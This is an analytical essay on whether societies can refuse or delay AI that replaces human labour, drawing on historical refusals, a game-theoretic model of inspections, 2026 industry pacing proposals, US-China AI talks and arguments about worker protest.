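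Barnett and colleagues conclude that nobody can forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though delaying or regulating it may be possible. They put AI in this category, and expect AI that replaces people to outcompete AI that only assists them. An AI assistant needs a person to use it, but a firm can run as many copies of a full substitute as it can afford.

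Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one person's refusal makes little difference. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray developed the telephone independently, so the world would still have had it if Bell had given up. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so their example doesn't show what happens when a law applies to every inventor at once.

### Drago's reply

Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, calls this view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that the Aztecs did not develop everything the Spanish had, and that they put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. The Romans made a concrete so durable that nobody could reproduce it for nearly two thousand years. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states, because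 they had other ways of settling disputes and working together.

These examples count against the idea that every society invents the same things in the same order. They give less reason to think that a society can do without a technology its competitors use. The Aztecs could do without carts for centuries partly because their neighbours had none either, and hardly any country is now isolated enough to do the same.

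Drago also objects that the inevitability claim can't be tested. If a society goes without some technology, defenders of the claim can reply that the technology offered no decisive advantage, or that not enough time has passed. And if full automation were bound to happen, Mechanize would not need to persuade engineers to work on it, yet it ends its essay by advertising for them. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they only want automation to happen sooner, but if a small company can speed it up, other people can presumably delay it.

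The most constructive part of Drago's reply is a proposal to support AI that augments people in the way governments and investors supported renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power before either could compete, and as production grew, costs fell until both could. Drago argues that workers threatened with replacement would be eager to buy tools that kept them competitive, and that having so many customers would help the tools improve quickly.

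A weakness in the comparison is that a worker with an AI assistant still needs a wage, which mass production doesn't reduce. A solar panel replaces the coal entirely, so the whole cost of the electricity can fall as panels get cheaper. Once a machine can do a job as well alone as with a person, employing the person only adds to the cost. Drago accepts that augmentation may not stay competitive at every task forever. His argument therefore supports delaying and shaping full automation better than it supports preventing it.

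### Four technologies that people tried to refuse

| | Who decided | What refusal cost | Substitutes | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power at Zwentendorf, Austria | Voters, in a referendum | A finished power station | Hydropower, coal, imported electricity | Since 1978 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Many governments, separately | Very little | Fertility treatment, adoption | Since the late 1990s |
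| Exporting British textile machinery | Parliament | Sales that machine makers lost | None as good, for foreign buyers | From 1774 to 1843 in law, but under 20 years in practice |
| Nuclear weapons | Each government, most of them under a 1968 treaty | Less ability to deter an attack | Protection by an ally, ordinary forces | Still holds in most countries, but nine have the weapons |

Austria had already built the Zwentendorf nuclear plant when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on. Voters rejected the plant by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The result was partly due to party politics, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if the plant lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote against it. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999. Austria had other sources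 of electricity, since it had plenty of rivers to dam and could buy power from its neighbours, some of which had nuclear plants.

Cloning people became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned it, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. These bans have been easy to keep because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would take that risk when they had other ways to have a child. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation of refusal is weak evidence that a society could decline a useful technology. Their point is fair when applied to AI, which can bring benefits within months.

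Britain's export ban was a different kind of refusal, since Parliament welcomed the machines at home but wanted to keep them from other countries. It also barred skilled workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and was spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. His success is further evidence that useful knowledge is hard to contain, but it doesn't show what would have happened if several countries had wanted to do without the machines.

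Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to classify. Nobody prevented their development, and the countries that built them first still have them. But in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are only nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Most governments accept inspections, which work fairly well because making the material for a bomb requires large, conspicuous plants. Refusal has sometimes had serious drawbacks, though. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that did not stop Russia from invading.

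### What made refusal last

Refusal lasted when people could get most of what they wanted in another way, and when rivals that adopted the technology gained little or gained it slowly. Austria's refusal of nuclear power also didn't depend on its neighbours, because it could leave its reactor at Zwentendorf unused even if they ran their own. Where the advantage was large, as with nuclear weapons, limiting how many countries had the technology took a treaty, inspections and powerful allies.

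AI that could replace human labour in general does badly on most of these conditions. Narrow medical systems and tools for workers could provide some of its benefits, but nothing else would be as useful to an employer if general labour-replacing AI were cheap enough. The potential gain is also enormous. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Mechanize's estimate that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year.

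A country would also find it hard to refuse alone. Austria could reject nuclear power and still buy nuclear electricity, because its aim was to avoid having a reactor. A country that rejected universal AI to protect its workers could not buy the cheap goods and services that such AI produced abroad, because these would put the same workers out of work. It would have to restrict much of its trade, and it would give up more as other countries got richer.

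Other conditions would make a ban easier. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build the most advanced AI, and they need large data centres, which inspectors could find more easily than a smuggled drawing of a loom. Nearly everyone who works for a living would also have something to lose from the technology, so many people could support a ban. A lasting refusal by one country still looks unlikely, but the few countries able to build the AI might manage a shared delay. Whether they would keep to it depends on what each could gain by cheating.

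### When rivals would hold back

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to build universal AI. The numbers in the table are invented; the first in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

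The dilemma arises only if both sides think a race is worse than joint restraint. If A's managers believe that full automation would be wonderful for everyone, they might value the race at 5 instead of 1. They would then reject any agreement to hold back, however good the inspections. Alternatively, A might expect to suffer even if it built the AI alone, perhaps because it could not control the system. If building alone were worth only 2, each side would hold back as long as it expected the other to.

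Inspections can change the outcome in the original game. Suppose there is a probability *q* that inspectors catch a secret builder early enough for the other side to start building as well, so that both end up with 1. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*

which is less than 3 if *q* is greater than one third. With inspections that good, neither side gains by cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement. But if building alone were worth 10, the inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats. The larger the advantage that Barnett and colleagues expect from full automation, the better the inspections have to be.

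Good inspections make it possible for rivals to cooperate with very little trust, but they don't guarantee restraint, because each side still does better by building if it expects the other to build. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, holding back is worthwhile only when the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If they catch 90%, a likelihood of about 6% is enough.

An agreement among companies is easier to enforce than one among countries, because a government can punish companies that cheat. Even if inspectors caught only one cheat in five, a fine worth more than 2 in the example would make cheating worse on average than complying. No authority can reliably fine the United States or China. Countries often keep agreements because they will need each other's cooperation again, but that may not be enough if one successful breach gives the cheat a permanent lead.

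The numbers also depend on who is deciding. A government that answers to voters might count mass unemployment as a large loss, but rulers who would like not to need their people's work might count it as a gain. Those rulers might then prefer a race that most of their citizens would rather avoid.

### Calls to pace development

Many people in AI companies describe their situation this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI down. The signatories wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

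In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

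That was possible because a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by holding back its best model. The dilemma begins at the second step. Amodei says parts of that step need government support because the law makes some cooperation between competitors difficult. In the game, evaluators raise *q*, and a government could add the fine.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. It proposes legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The plan is meant to delay AI only briefly, but Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger of losing control of AI systems. Amodei also wants more time for the public to deliberate about how society uses the technology, which leaves open whether the public may refuse it. The speed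 limits might delay universal AI as a side effect, but a company could comply with them and still aim to replace every worker.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Outside evaluators could still make a later law easier to enforce, but a moral obligation does little to change what a company gains by breaking its promise.

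### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China began discussing AI while still competing to develop it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

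The governments' accounts differed even on the technology's name. The White House said both sides had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If the agreement applied to soldiers and police as well as to major strikes, it could preserve some of people's political leverage, because a human officer can refuse to fire on a crowd.

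None of these agreements limits what either country may build, so they don't yet change the incentives to compete. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Out-of-control AI would threaten both governments, but mass unemployment might not, and neither government has described replacing workers as something the two should prevent together.

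The incident channel could still be a start, because governments that get used to reporting accidents might later accept inspections of data centres, as nuclear powers came to accept inspections of each other's missiles. Amodei wants the United States to combine cooperation with export controls. The British precedent suggests that such controls delay a rival only for a limited time, though an advanced chip is much harder to copy than a spinning machine.

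### Whether unrest could produce a ban

Angry workers might force governments to restrain AI. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, that unrest over lost jobs could lead to a lasting international ban on advanced AI research. Their main concern is that AI might wipe out humanity, and they see unemployment as a way to win support for preventing that.

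Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested using AI accidents to build support for a ban. In response, Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would work better. A company can dismiss an accident as a fault it has fixed, but can't easily do that with millions of unemployed people. Trade unions already exist in many countries and can organise across borders. Owners of small businesses might join them if AI threatened their firms too.

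The argument works only if automation is fast. If jobs disappear gradually, some people find other work, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and those who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run, and oppose policies such as a basic income that would make job losses easier to bear. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but defend it partly by arguing that people generally accept a firm's right to replace workers with machines.

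That defence is weak. People accept automation partly because they expect most workers to benefit eventually, and this strategy would deny help to the unemployed to keep them angry. It would probably also fail once people knew about it, since a union has little reason to trust allies who wanted its members to lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this credibility problem, as well as the danger that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power instead of leading to a ban.

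Protest might also come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI might become dangerous before enough people had lost their jobs. They reply that AI companies have to sell products before then to keep their investors, so widespread automation would probably come first. But they do not discuss whether workers would still have any power by the time they protested, since a strike puts no pressure on an employer who has already replaced the strikers with machines.

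Workers who could still do damage by striking might not want to strike. If wages peaked shortly before collapsing, as they can in Korinek and Suh's model, these workers would have a great deal of bargaining power but would also be earning more than ever.

The Luddites, whom Sterri and Skjelbred mention as an example of anger at machines, were English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811. They had little political power, since few of them could vote, and Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking a capital crime. Displaced workers in a modern democracy can vote, so they might win a ban at an election even after strikes had stopped working, provided the government still obeyed the result.

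Protest is more likely to succeed if it comes before jobs are lost, as it did for the American dockworkers and Hollywood screenwriters. Sterri and Skjelbred think the expectation of losing work could also mobilise people. Many Americans already have that expectation, but few have acted on it so far. If people waited for unemployment to rise, they would have a stronger motive to protest but less leverage, so the unrest would have to come early to produce a lasting ban.

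### Delay and shaping

Some developers could delay universal AI without the rest, but the length of the delay would depend on which ones stopped. If the leading companies stopped and the next group was two years behind, the delay would be about two years, or longer if that group stopped too. Each extension would need more participants, including countries with less to lose from a race. Preventing universal AI permanently would require keeping every later developer in an agreement, even as better chips and methods made the AI cheaper to build.

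Shaping the technology is easier for one country to do alone. Whatever its rivals do, a country can reserve certain jobs for people, spread the ownership of capital or pay for tools that make workers more productive, though foreign competition limits how much it can spend. Drago suggests developing AI systems that each learn from one person and work only for that person. A plumber's system might contain twenty years of information about local pipes and customers that a general model would lack. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building this technology, so he has a commercial interest in it, as Mechanize does in full automation.

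Such systems could help people earn a living for longer, especially where their knowledge is hard to copy. But if the plumber's system could eventually do the work alone, the plumber's income would come from owning it and would depend on courts protecting that ownership. Drago also proposes powerful narrow systems and cheap models that small businesses could run on their own computers. But enough narrow systems together could also replace most workers.

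Drago wants this work to start now because most people still have wages to spend. If they lost their incomes first, companies would have fewer customers for augmentation tools, which help people compete, and the tools could become too expensive to develop. Governments could pay for the research instead, but they too could raise the money more easily while they can still tax wages.
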